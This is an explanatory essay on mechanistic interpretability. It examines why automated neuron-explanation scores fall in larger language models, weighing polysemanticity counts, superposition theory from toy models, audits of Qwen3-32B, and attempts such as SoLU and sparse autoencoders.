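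Short explanations penalize neurons with several jobs, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Imagine a neuron that is either on or off, fires rarely, and divides its activity equally among k unrelated jobs. A phrase that describes one of these jobs perfectly and the others not at all will get a score of about

r = 1 / √k

A neuron with two equally common jobs scores 0.71, and one with four scores 0.5. If larger models went from two jobs per neuron to four, short explanations would score about 0.2 lower even if the explainer made no mistakes. But for multiple jobs alone to explain GPT-2 XL's average of 0.15, each neuron would need about 44 equally common jobs, which would be extreme. This is only a rough guide, because real neurons aren't on-off switches and their jobs aren't equally common. Still, poor explanations or poor simulations probably account for part of the low average.

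A less obvious problem is that the score depends on how a neuron's activity is spread across the excerpts. Chen uses a standard result to divide the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The term r_w measures how well the simulator predicts which tokens within an excerpt are more active than others, and r_b measures how well it predicts which excerpts are more active on average. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between excerpts rather than within them, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations.

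If r_w is 0.1, r_b is 0.8 and η̂ is 0.5, the simulator is good at recognizing the right excerpts but poor at finding the right tokens. The score is then 0.275 when η is 0.5 but only 0.165 when η is 0.2, although the simulator is no worse at either task. η tends to be high for a neuron that is active throughout a passage about medicine and low for one that fires on a single word in each passage, because one active token barely changes the average activation of an excerpt. A shift toward neurons that fire on single words could therefore lower the average score in larger models.

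In Chen's sample of GPT-2 XL neurons, η averages 0.288. A simulator would get this score by predicting each excerpt's true average activation for every token in it. GPT-4 scored well below that. A fair comparison of model sizes would report the within-excerpt part of the score separately, because that part depends on identifying which words the neuron responds to.

### Later tests across sizes

No later study appears to have repeated OpenAI's experiment by scoring ordinary neurons with one method across several sizes of the same model family. OpenAI's published data doesn't allow that comparison either. In July 2023 OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 small, but it used a slightly different method and warned that the results aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL.

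A month later, OpenAI also disclosed a bug in the GPT-2 activations used for the paper. The team had run the models with a faster approximation of GeLU instead of the original function. In GPT-2 small, half of the activations were off by less than 0.01, and 99.9% by less than 0.18. These errors are small for a neuron that peaks at 3 or more, so the bug probably had little effect on the scores.

The closest thing to a replication is the set of ordinary models that Korznikov and colleagues trained to compare with their sparse one. The ordinary models differ only in the width of their MLP layers.

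| Neurons per layer | Share of excerpts classified correctly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

The scores don't fall as the layers get wider, and they may even rise, although the intervals for neighboring widths overlap. All three models had five layers and a residual stream of the same width, and they were trained on the same children's stories, so the widest had 32 times as many neurons as the narrowest for roughly the same material. Superposition would predict less crowding in the wider models, and so more readable neurons. Commercial models, by contrast, also get deeper and learn more about the world as they grow. The experiment still shows that adding neurons doesn't by itself make them harder to explain.

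Models designed to be interpretable can become easier to interpret as they grow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with an added module that represents human-understandable concepts. All four of its measures of interpretability improved across a thousandfold range of training compute. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that larger interpretable models separate concepts more cleanly. These results count against the idea that size always makes a model harder to interpret. They don't conflict with OpenAI's finding, because these models were trained to represent readable concepts and ordinary neurons are not.

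In another experiment, the explainer grew with the subject. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), researchers trained small adapters that let a model describe vectors taken from its own activations. They used four Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models gave better descriptions. To check whether this was only because larger models know more, the researchers also had each model describe the same topics directly, without naming them. These direct descriptions stopped improving much at an intermediate size, while self-descriptions kept getting better. The vectors stood for whole topics, which are probably easier to name than whatever a typical neuron responds to. But the trend is the opposite of what OpenAI found, possibly because the larger subjects didn't have to rely on a fixed explainer.

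An average over all neurons can also hide opposite trends. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which behave similarly in independently trained models, in language models with up to 30 billion parameters. In larger models, these neurons were more numerous and more selective but made up a smaller share of the total. The other neurons also grew in number but stayed less selective. Selectivity is different from an explanation score, but if more selective neurons tend to score higher, the average score could fall with model size even while the Rosetta neurons became easier to explain.

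## What counts as one job for a neuron

Testing whether neurons in larger models have more jobs requires a way to count a neuron's jobs.

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* turns this definition into a count by dividing all the passages that strongly activate a neuron into K groups, so that a single concept is responsible for the activations in each group. The neuron is monosemantic if K is 1 and polysemantic if K is 2 or more. But this definition doesn't specify how strong an activation has to be or when two concepts count as different, so two researchers can get different values of K for the same neuron.

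K also describes only what activates a neuron, not why. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways for a neuron to be polysemantic without superposition. In one of them, a layer has enough neurons for all its features, but the features' directions don't line up with single neurons. Suppose feature A raises neurons 1 and 2 by 0.7 each, while feature B raises neuron 1 by 0.7 and lowers neuron 2 by 0.7. Neuron 1 responds to both features, even though their directions are perpendicular and so the features don't interfere with each other.

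### Four choices behind every count

Here is an invented neuron, loosely modeled on the *Titanic* neuron that Cammarata describes. Its activation is 10 in passages about the *Titanic*, 6 after phrases like "we're all in the same", 3 in passages about steam engines and −8 in passages about airports.

| Counting rule | Groups | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Both poles, all activations | *Titanic*, "in the same", steam engines, airports | 4 |
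| Positive pole only | *Titanic*, "in the same", steam engines | 3 |
| Positive pole, at least half the maximum | *Titanic*, "in the same" | 2 |
| As above, but also considering the next word | Ships and boats | 1 |

Treating positive and negative activations separately reduces the number of jobs by one here. It makes a bigger difference for gated neurons than for the neurons in GPT-2, whose negative activations are always close to zero.

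According to Cammarata, the things that activate a neuron weakly are mostly related to those that activate it strongly. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Choosing a cutoff for which activations to count is harder. Some researchers keep a fixed percentage of tokens, and others keep activations above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, the top 1% of tokens would include 99 on which it doesn't fire for every one on which it does. A cutoff at half the maximum would exclude the tokens on which it doesn't fire. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to take each neuron's range and sparsity into account.

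The next word matters because a language model's task is to predict it. The real *Titanic* neuron sometimes fired on text that looked unrelated to ships, and Cammarata found that it was often detecting that "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it considered only the preceding text. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe can look polysemantic for the same reason, since a password-cracking tool and a Gospel share little except the name that follows.

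The last row of the table also depends on treating the *Titanic* and "boat" as similar enough to belong together. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one reader might count as one job and another as two. Cammarata doesn't think this choice matters much. An explanation score depends on whether one short phrase can cover both.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

Olah and colleagues explicitly ruled out a shared feature as the reason an InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Cammarata, a co-author, now thinks ruling it out was a mistake.

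*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, summarizes the new interpretation that the neuron detects V shapes. It responds to foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, car fronts and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The original researchers had relied partly on synthetic images optimized to make the neuron fire. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so these images often included whiskers and fur that weren't essential to the neuron's firing. Cammarata's team made synthetic images that activated the network more as real images do. They also looked at what suppressed the neuron most, which the original researchers hadn't used to interpret it.

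If the neuron detects V shapes, it should fire on a plain V on a blank background and stop firing when the V is changed to a circle. If it detects cats and cars, it should respond little to the plain V. Olah and colleagues used synthetic drawings of this kind to test neurons that detect curves. The V-shape description also has to cover the cat legs in the original description and be narrow enough to exclude most other pictures, because almost any photograph contains a V somewhere.

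Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. They later realized that this pattern helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Failing to see a connection between a neuron's triggers is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons have triggers that share no common element but are linked in a chain. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also fired on "diy", and eventually on the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would probably call them unrelated.

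Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for the way a neuron extends to something close to what it already detects, then to something close to that, much as a branch grows smaller branches. In a vision example from 雷峰网, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually reaches broccoli. Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote. At that time, Cammarata had not watched neurons grow during training.

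In arbitrary mixing, as the superposition account describes it, a network that runs out of neurons puts features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well. Knowing that a neuron responds to cats would therefore give almost no information about its other triggers, whereas under recursive generalization it would be a useful clue to them.

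A determined reader can find a chain between almost any two things. If rapeseed can lead to broccoli by way of dogs, it could presumably lead to many other things. One check would be to ask the same reader to connect triggers taken at random from different neurons. If the reader succeeded about as often as with real neurons, the chains would mean little. Saved copies of the model from different points in training are better evidence, because they show whether the intermediate triggers came first.

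Whether the mixture is arbitrary matters less for explanation scores. No short phrase covers "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" unless it lists them. If GPT-4 names only one, the score will drop just as it would for three unrelated triggers. Related triggers help only if they let the explainer guess the missing ones or find a phrase that covers them all.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata sorted neuron poles into three groups. About 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also examined smaller sets more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

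Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on the cutoff for weak activations, the neuron's depth in the network and what the reader counts as one thing. "One main job" is also a looser standard than monosemanticity, since it allows offshoots. The estimates apply to each pole of a neuron separately. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have two jobs in total.

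The audit has no separate group for poles with several unrelated jobs. These would presumably be among the 2–4% that are not understood, along with any whose simple job nobody has spotted. So arbitrary mixtures are rare in this model if the auditors can reliably tell a real connection from an imagined one. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

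The figures from 2023 were much lower. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 1.7% and 90% figures count different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. OpenAI's figure requires a written explanation that predicts activations token by token, while a pole passes Cammarata's audit if its triggers seem to belong together. A pole described as "passages about sailing" could easily pass the audit, but that explanation could still get a low score because it doesn't indicate which words matter.

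Other researchers doubt the wider conclusions, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's estimate could be right even if the audit is accurate, because knowing what activates each neuron is much less than knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

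### Clustering a neuron's triggers

A clustering program can replace the reader's judgment with a fixed rule. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, did this for GPT-2 small. Where a neuron adds up the products of its inputs and weights, Foote keeps them separate:

e = h ⊙ w

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP layer, w is the vector of the neuron's input weights, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The result, e, shows which parts of the input made the neuron fire. Foote measures the distance between two of these vectors as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. The program then merges nearby examples into clusters until the remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart.

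Suppose that three tokens produce these vectors:

- A = (2, 1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 0, 1, 2)
- C = (1, 2, 0, 0)

Each adds up to 3, so the neuron is equally active on all three tokens. A and C are 0.2 apart, and B is 1 away from both. The neuron therefore has two jobs if the cutoff is 0.5 and three if it is 0.1.

For each neuron, Foote took up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation, keeping the first 100 rather than the strongest 100 to get more variety. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Foote found that neurons with several related but distinct behaviors were quite common. Another neuron's main behavior outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1, so a person reading its top passages would very likely have called it monosemantic.

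This method uses the model's internal values, so it doesn't depend on how people or another model rate similarity. But the individual entries of the residual stream are partly arbitrary, and mixing them in a way that leaves every activation unchanged could still change the number of clusters.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a separate model to judge similarity. They take the images that activate a neuron most, convert each to a vector with a model such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, and split the vectors into two clusters. Their measure of polysemanticity then comes down to

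polysemanticity = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the sums of the vectors in each cluster. The program always makes two clusters, even for a neuron with one job, but in that case they should be similar and the result close to 0. The measure therefore gives a degree of polysemanticity rather than a number of jobs, and it can't distinguish two jobs from five.

CLIP would probably place a fox's face far from a jet of flame, so a V-shape detector could look highly polysemantic by this measure. Dreyer and colleagues note a similar problem with clarity, their measure of the average similarity of all the examples. Clarity is low if the examples contain distracting elements, but also if the concept is very abstract and its examples look unrelated at first glance, so a low value can't show whether a neuron has many jobs or one abstract job.

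*NeuronScope* works with descriptions instead. One language model reads the top passages and lists every plausible trigger. Another breaks the list into single conditions, and a clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings. The system then rewrites each cluster's explanation over several rounds to raise its correlation with the neuron's activations. The ranges in the table below cover four layers of each model.

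| Model | Clusters per neuron | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.55–0.66 |

The largest model has the most clusters and the lowest scores, as we would expect if neurons in larger models each did more jobs. But the three models come from different companies and were trained differently, so size may not be the reason. Within Llama, fewer clusters don't always go with higher scores. Layer 31 has the fewest clusters of the four layers tested, but its score of 0.41 is well below layer 20's 0.52. The number of clusters doesn't rise steadily with depth in any of the three models.

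Rewriting the explanations raised their scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 without changing the number of clusters. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from the wording rather than the number of jobs.

*NeuronScope* finds more than two clusters per neuron in Qwen3-4B, while Cammarata finds one main job for most poles in the larger Qwen3-32B. The two results may conflict less than they seem. *NeuronScope* deliberately starts from every plausible cue and can make fine distinctions, such as putting a neuron's responses to causes and to prepositions in separate clusters. Cammarata would count a small, related cluster as an offshoot of the main job.

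### What several jobs do to a score

The effect of multiple jobs on a correlation score is easy to calculate for a simplified neuron, however one counts the jobs. Suppose the neuron has k triggers that never occur on the same token, each present on a share p of tokens. The neuron outputs 1 when any of them is present and 0 otherwise. The explanation describes one trigger, and the simulator follows that description perfectly.

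The neuron is active on a share kp of tokens, so the variance of its activations is kp(1 − kp). The simulated activations have a variance of p(1 − p). Both are 1 on a share p of tokens, so their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is p − kp × p, or p(1 − kp). The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r = p(1 − kp) / √[kp(1 − kp) × p(1 − p)] = √[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))]

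If the triggers are rare, 1 − kp and 1 − p are both close to 1, and the formula reduces to 1/√k, which is 0.5 for four jobs. More common triggers lower the score further. With four triggers that are each present on 10% of tokens, the score is 0.41.

When triggers are rare, an explanation that names m of a neuron's k triggers scores about √(m/k). For a neuron with four triggers, naming two gives about 0.71 and naming three gives about 0.87. Naming all four gives exactly 1, however common the triggers are.

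A real neuron's jobs are seldom equally common or equally strong, and leaving a small one out of an explanation lowers the score only slightly. For Foote's neuron with a 50-to-1 split, an explanation covering only the main behavior would score about 0.99 if both behaviors activated the neuron equally strongly. Leaving out an offshoot that is as common as the main job but half as strong would reduce the score to 0.89. A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron has only one job, and most of the offshoots Cammarata describes would hardly affect it.

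The explainer could also choose a broader phrase that covers all the jobs but includes some wrong tokens. For a neuron that is rarely active, and either on or off, the score is approximately

r ≈ √(recall × precision)

If a neuron has four equal jobs, a precise description of one has 25% recall and 100% precision, so it scores 0.5. A phrase that covers all four scores higher if more than a quarter of its predictions are correct.

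Extra jobs lower the score only if the explanation omits some or describes them too loosely. A complete and precise list of jobs would get a perfect score in this calculation, even if the jobs were unrelated. GPT-4 had to be brief, but it also saw only five top excerpts per neuron. If a neuron had four jobs, each equally likely to appear in any excerpt, the five excerpts would include all four only 23% of the time. For most such neurons, GPT-4 could not have written a complete list from those excerpts even if OpenAI had asked for one.

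## More superposition as the cause

One explanation for the falling scores is that larger models pack more features into each neuron. The theory behind it comes from very small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data in 2022. They made up the features, so they knew how many there were and could see where the network represented each one.

### Two features in one dimension

Each input to these toy models is a list of n numbers, x, in which every number is the strength of one feature and most are zero. The model has to compress the list into a shorter one, h, with m numbers, and then rebuild the original:

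h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the model reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The entries of b are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

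averaged over many inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so an error on a feature with an importance of 2 costs twice as much as the same error on a feature with an importance of 1.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present, its strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both by giving them weights of +1 and −1.

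If the two features share the dimension, h is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear model never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. When the features are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are off by 0.3, so the loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

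Dropping a feature and always predicting zero for it gives a loss equal to the average of its square. The feature is present with probability p, and its strength is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its square averages 1/3 when it is present, so the loss is p/3. Sharing adds no loss unless both features are present, which happens with probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6. The two squared errors together average 1/3, so the loss from sharing is p²/3.

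With p = 0.05, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.0167 and sharing gives a loss of 0.00083, which is 20 times smaller. If the model predicts the dropped feature's average, p/2, instead of zero, the loss from dropping it falls to p/3 − p²/4, and sharing with these weights is then better only if p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. So sharing a dimension helps only if the features are usually absent.

Larger versions behaved the same way. With 20 features and five dimensions, a model trained on dense features kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the model stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

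### From overlapping directions to mixed neurons

This toy model demonstrates superposition, but it can't show that neurons are mixed, because the entries of h aren't neurons. As with the entries of the residual stream, no activation function acts on each one separately. Rotating h and adjusting W to match would mix the features differently without changing the outputs, since the outputs depend on W only through WᵀW.

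The solution with weights of +1 and −1 would also fail in an ordinary neuron. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero whenever only the second feature is present, so the neuron would lose that feature. A gated neuron could represent both features, one at each pole, and someone who examined the poles separately would find one feature at each instead of a single mixed neuron.

Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer. When features were dense, many neurons represented one feature each, and as features became sparser, neurons took on several. But this model had no use for the hidden ReLU and would get around it if it could, so they also gave a network a task that needs one. It had to compute the absolute value of each feature, now between −1 and 1, which takes two neurons per feature:

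|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If features don't share neurons, 40 neurons can do this for 20 features. The researchers gave the network 100 features, and when these were sparse enough, it represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron appears to respond to one feature at its strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron has a similar profile, except that its weaker triggers are related to the main one.

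Polysemantic neurons can still be useful. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents six unrelated features, each of which sets a different pair of neurons to 1. To detect a feature, the next layer adds the values of its two neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If only the feature on neurons 1 and 2 is present, its detector outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the other five output 0. Each neuron responds to three features, yet the next layer can tell all six apart when only one is present. But if the features on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 3 and 4 occur together, all four neurons switch on and all six detectors output 1, four of them wrongly.

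The best explanation of one job would score about 1/√3, or 0.58, for each of these neurons, according to the formula for a neuron with several equal jobs.

### The argument in four premises

To get from toy models to the falling scores, one has to accept four claims:

1. Useful features outnumber a model's neurons.
2. The model stores the excess in its neurons instead of leaving it out.
3. The excess grows with model size, relative to the number of neurons.
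4. More mixing lowers explanation scores.

The first three determine how many jobs the average neuron has:

jobs per neuron = features stored × neurons per feature / number of neurons

In the invented layer, this is 6 × 2 / 4 = 3.

The first premise is plausible for language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with a modest public presence, such as several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear less than once per million tokens. If every such person is a feature, there could easily be more features than neurons.

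But a model can know a fact without having a separate feature for it. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. A neuron for French cities could help recall thousands of facts while representing only that concept. A set of 1,000 such neurons contains more than 166 million possible groups of three.

Counting features directly is difficult. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on a layer of 512 neurons. They chose those sizes in advance, so the sizes don't show how many features the layer had. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a stricter test of whether a specified decoder can recover more features than the layer has neurons. A list of neuron labels can't establish this, however many labels each neuron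 has.

### Does the excess end up in the neurons?

A model that has too few neurons can also leave features out or merge them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how a toy model divides its capacity among features according to their sparsity and importance. In Elhage and colleagues' models, two features that tend to occur together can merge, so that the model stores roughly their sum and loses the difference.

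Cammarata describes something similar in versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 that span a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

Cammarata also rejects the circuit first used as an example of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. In the invented layer, mixing features is useful only because the next layer can separate them again. If nothing recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, their activity isn't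 stored information about cars.

Even in an artificial example, a low loss with too few neurons isn't enough to demonstrate superposition. One small network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than it could have reached by computing only 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the gain to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. Removing the mixing eliminated the gain. This result doesn't undermine Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value model.

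Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition than ordinary models, because they can hold many more neurons for the same amount of computation. In preliminary audits, Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. This is hard to reconcile with heavy superposition in ordinary models, though such rough audits could have missed a small difference.

Researchers still disagree about this premise. As late as August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson) described neurons as polysemantic and superposition as a way for models to maximize their capacity.

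### Superposition in the residual stream

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (November 2026) accepts that something like superposition compresses features in the residual stream but doubts that it does so in MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity, because compression is unnecessary anywhere in a network with spare capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons for doubting superposition in MLP neurons.

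The first objection is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, because even rare features can add up to a lot of interference. If a model has a million features and each is present on one token in 10,000, an average of about 100 are present on each token. A defender can reply that a model can limit which features interfere with each other. In toy models with groups of features that occur together, Elhage and colleagues found that the features within a group had nearly perpendicular directions. The overlaps were mostly between features from different groups, which rarely occurred together.

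Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons write to a stream with only 1,600 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. A single MLP layer has 6,400 neurons, four for every dimension of the stream. But sharing neurons could still help if a layer has more than 6,400 useful things to compute.

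Linsefors thinks it is probably not worthwhile for a model to correct the errors that interference causes. The best counterargument is that small errors take almost no extra resources to correct. In the toy models, slightly negative constants in b push small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU removes them. Larger errors take more resources. In the absolute-value network, some neurons that stored two features needed a second neuron to suppress the resulting interference, which the network could have used for something else.

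Linsefors's last reason is a measurement made with VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), a method developed by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. VPD splits a model's weights into simple subcomponents, only a few of which should matter on any input. Linsefors points out that VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas a layer that computes more things than it has neurons should yield more. But VPD could undercount, because a method designed to find a few simple parts could merge or miss those that matter on very few tokens. Superposition should favor these rare features.

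Linsefors's view allows for neurons that look mixed. Turner and colleagues explain that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the narrow residual stream, which creates feature connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. A neuron could therefore pick up faint signals from unrelated features and activate weakly on their tokens. Those activations would lower its score on random text even if the neuron had only one function.

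This kind of interference could get worse as models get deeper. Each layer of GPT-2 has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream they write to. Across all layers, that adds up to 96 neurons per dimension in GPT-2 medium and 192 in GPT-2 XL. But most of those neurons are inactive on any given token, and later layers can cancel what earlier ones wrote, so the noise need not double from medium to XL.

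### Does the excess grow with size?

The third premise doesn't follow from the toy model. Larger models learn more features, but they also have more neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features it learned. The number of features per dimension therefore stayed the same, as long as there were many more features than dimensions. If a network already stores every useful feature, adding dimensions leaves it with fewer features per dimension.

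The average number of features per neuron rises only if the number of stored features grows faster than the number of neurons, or if each feature spreads over more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. If each feature uses the same number of neurons in both models, the largest must store more than 36 times as many features to have more features per neuron.

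Research on storing facts offers some support for this. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models stored facts at close to the best possible rate. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for F facts is proportional to F log F. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times the parameters of the smallest, so it could hold somewhat less than 100 times as many facts, or a little more than twice as many per neuron. This would be a good argument for the third premise if every fact needed its own feature, but facts that share a few general features need not add jobs to any neuron.

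Sparsity offers a more direct explanation for increased superposition. In the toy models, rarer features can share dimensions with less interference, so the number of features per dimension rises as features become sparser. A larger model may have already learned the common features and add mostly rare ones, so it could fit more of them into each neuron without much interference.

Elhage and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why later layers of InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons. Those layers detect higher-level features, which occur less often. Cammarata has since retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The objects in the images were as rare as before, so rarity alone can't have caused the polysemanticity in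 the original network.

Direct evidence has to come from comparing language models of different sizes, and it is not simple to interpret. For example, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger absolute number.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Even if neurons in larger models do have more jobs, superposition need not be the reason. The features may instead have perpendicular directions that don't line up with single neurons. Multiplying two numbers is a practical example, because a network can use the identity

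xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

One group of neurons responds to x + y and another to x − y. Every neuron appears to mix two inputs, even though there are only two quantities to represent and more than enough neurons for both.

A feature might also not be a direction. For example, a neuron's activation could mean one thing around 3 and another around 8, and no fixed direction would capture the information in that level.

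The layer may instead use a code. Thirteen neurons that are either on or off have 8,192 possible patterns, so they can give that many people a different pattern each. Each neuron would be on for half of those people, who need not have anything in common. A reader would call all 13 neurons highly polysemantic, even though no person has a separate direction.

Defenders of superposition can reply that these cases seem unlikely to account for most mixed neurons. Activation functions encourage features to line up with neurons, and there is a lot of evidence that models store much of their information as directions. A dense code would also need many neurons to be active at once, but most neurons in language models are close to zero most of the time. The distinction still matters because a rotated set of features could be recovered exactly, whereas features in superposition always interfere to some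 extent.

A neuron can also come to represent several features by accident during training. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. They found that random starting weights can push several features toward the same neuron, and that noise or a penalty favoring sparse activity can keep them there. They showed this mathematically in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

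If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, such accidents would, by a rough estimate, put about five pairs of features on the same neuron, even though roughly 900 neurons would remain unused. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, there would be about 50 such pairs, so the share of features affected would stay the same. Like superposition, accidental mixing gets worse in larger models only if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons. When neurons are plentiful, accidents affect too few features to explain why most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored so poorly.

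### Attempts to train the mixing away

If superposition causes mixing, a model that can't use superposition should have cleaner neurons. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2022 by replacing the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the inputs to all the neurons in a layer into shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. Each input is then multiplied by its share. In a layer of four neurons, inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 produce outputs of about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, while four inputs of 1 produce four outputs of 0.25. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread evenly over several becomes much weaker.

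SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could interpret on quick inspection from about a third to more than half, with little loss of performance. But the models needed an extra normalizing step to perform that well, and this step can scale small activations back up. The researchers suspected that SoLU made some features easier to see by pushing others into small activations, where they would be even harder to find.

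Bricken and colleagues later trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together. Each feature is followed by its own token, which the model has to predict.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss because it always halves the number of possible tokens. Language models train on this kind of loss, so the same incentive applies to them.

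The team therefore gave up on designing clean models and turned to sparse autoencoders. They studied an ordinary one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens, the model whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

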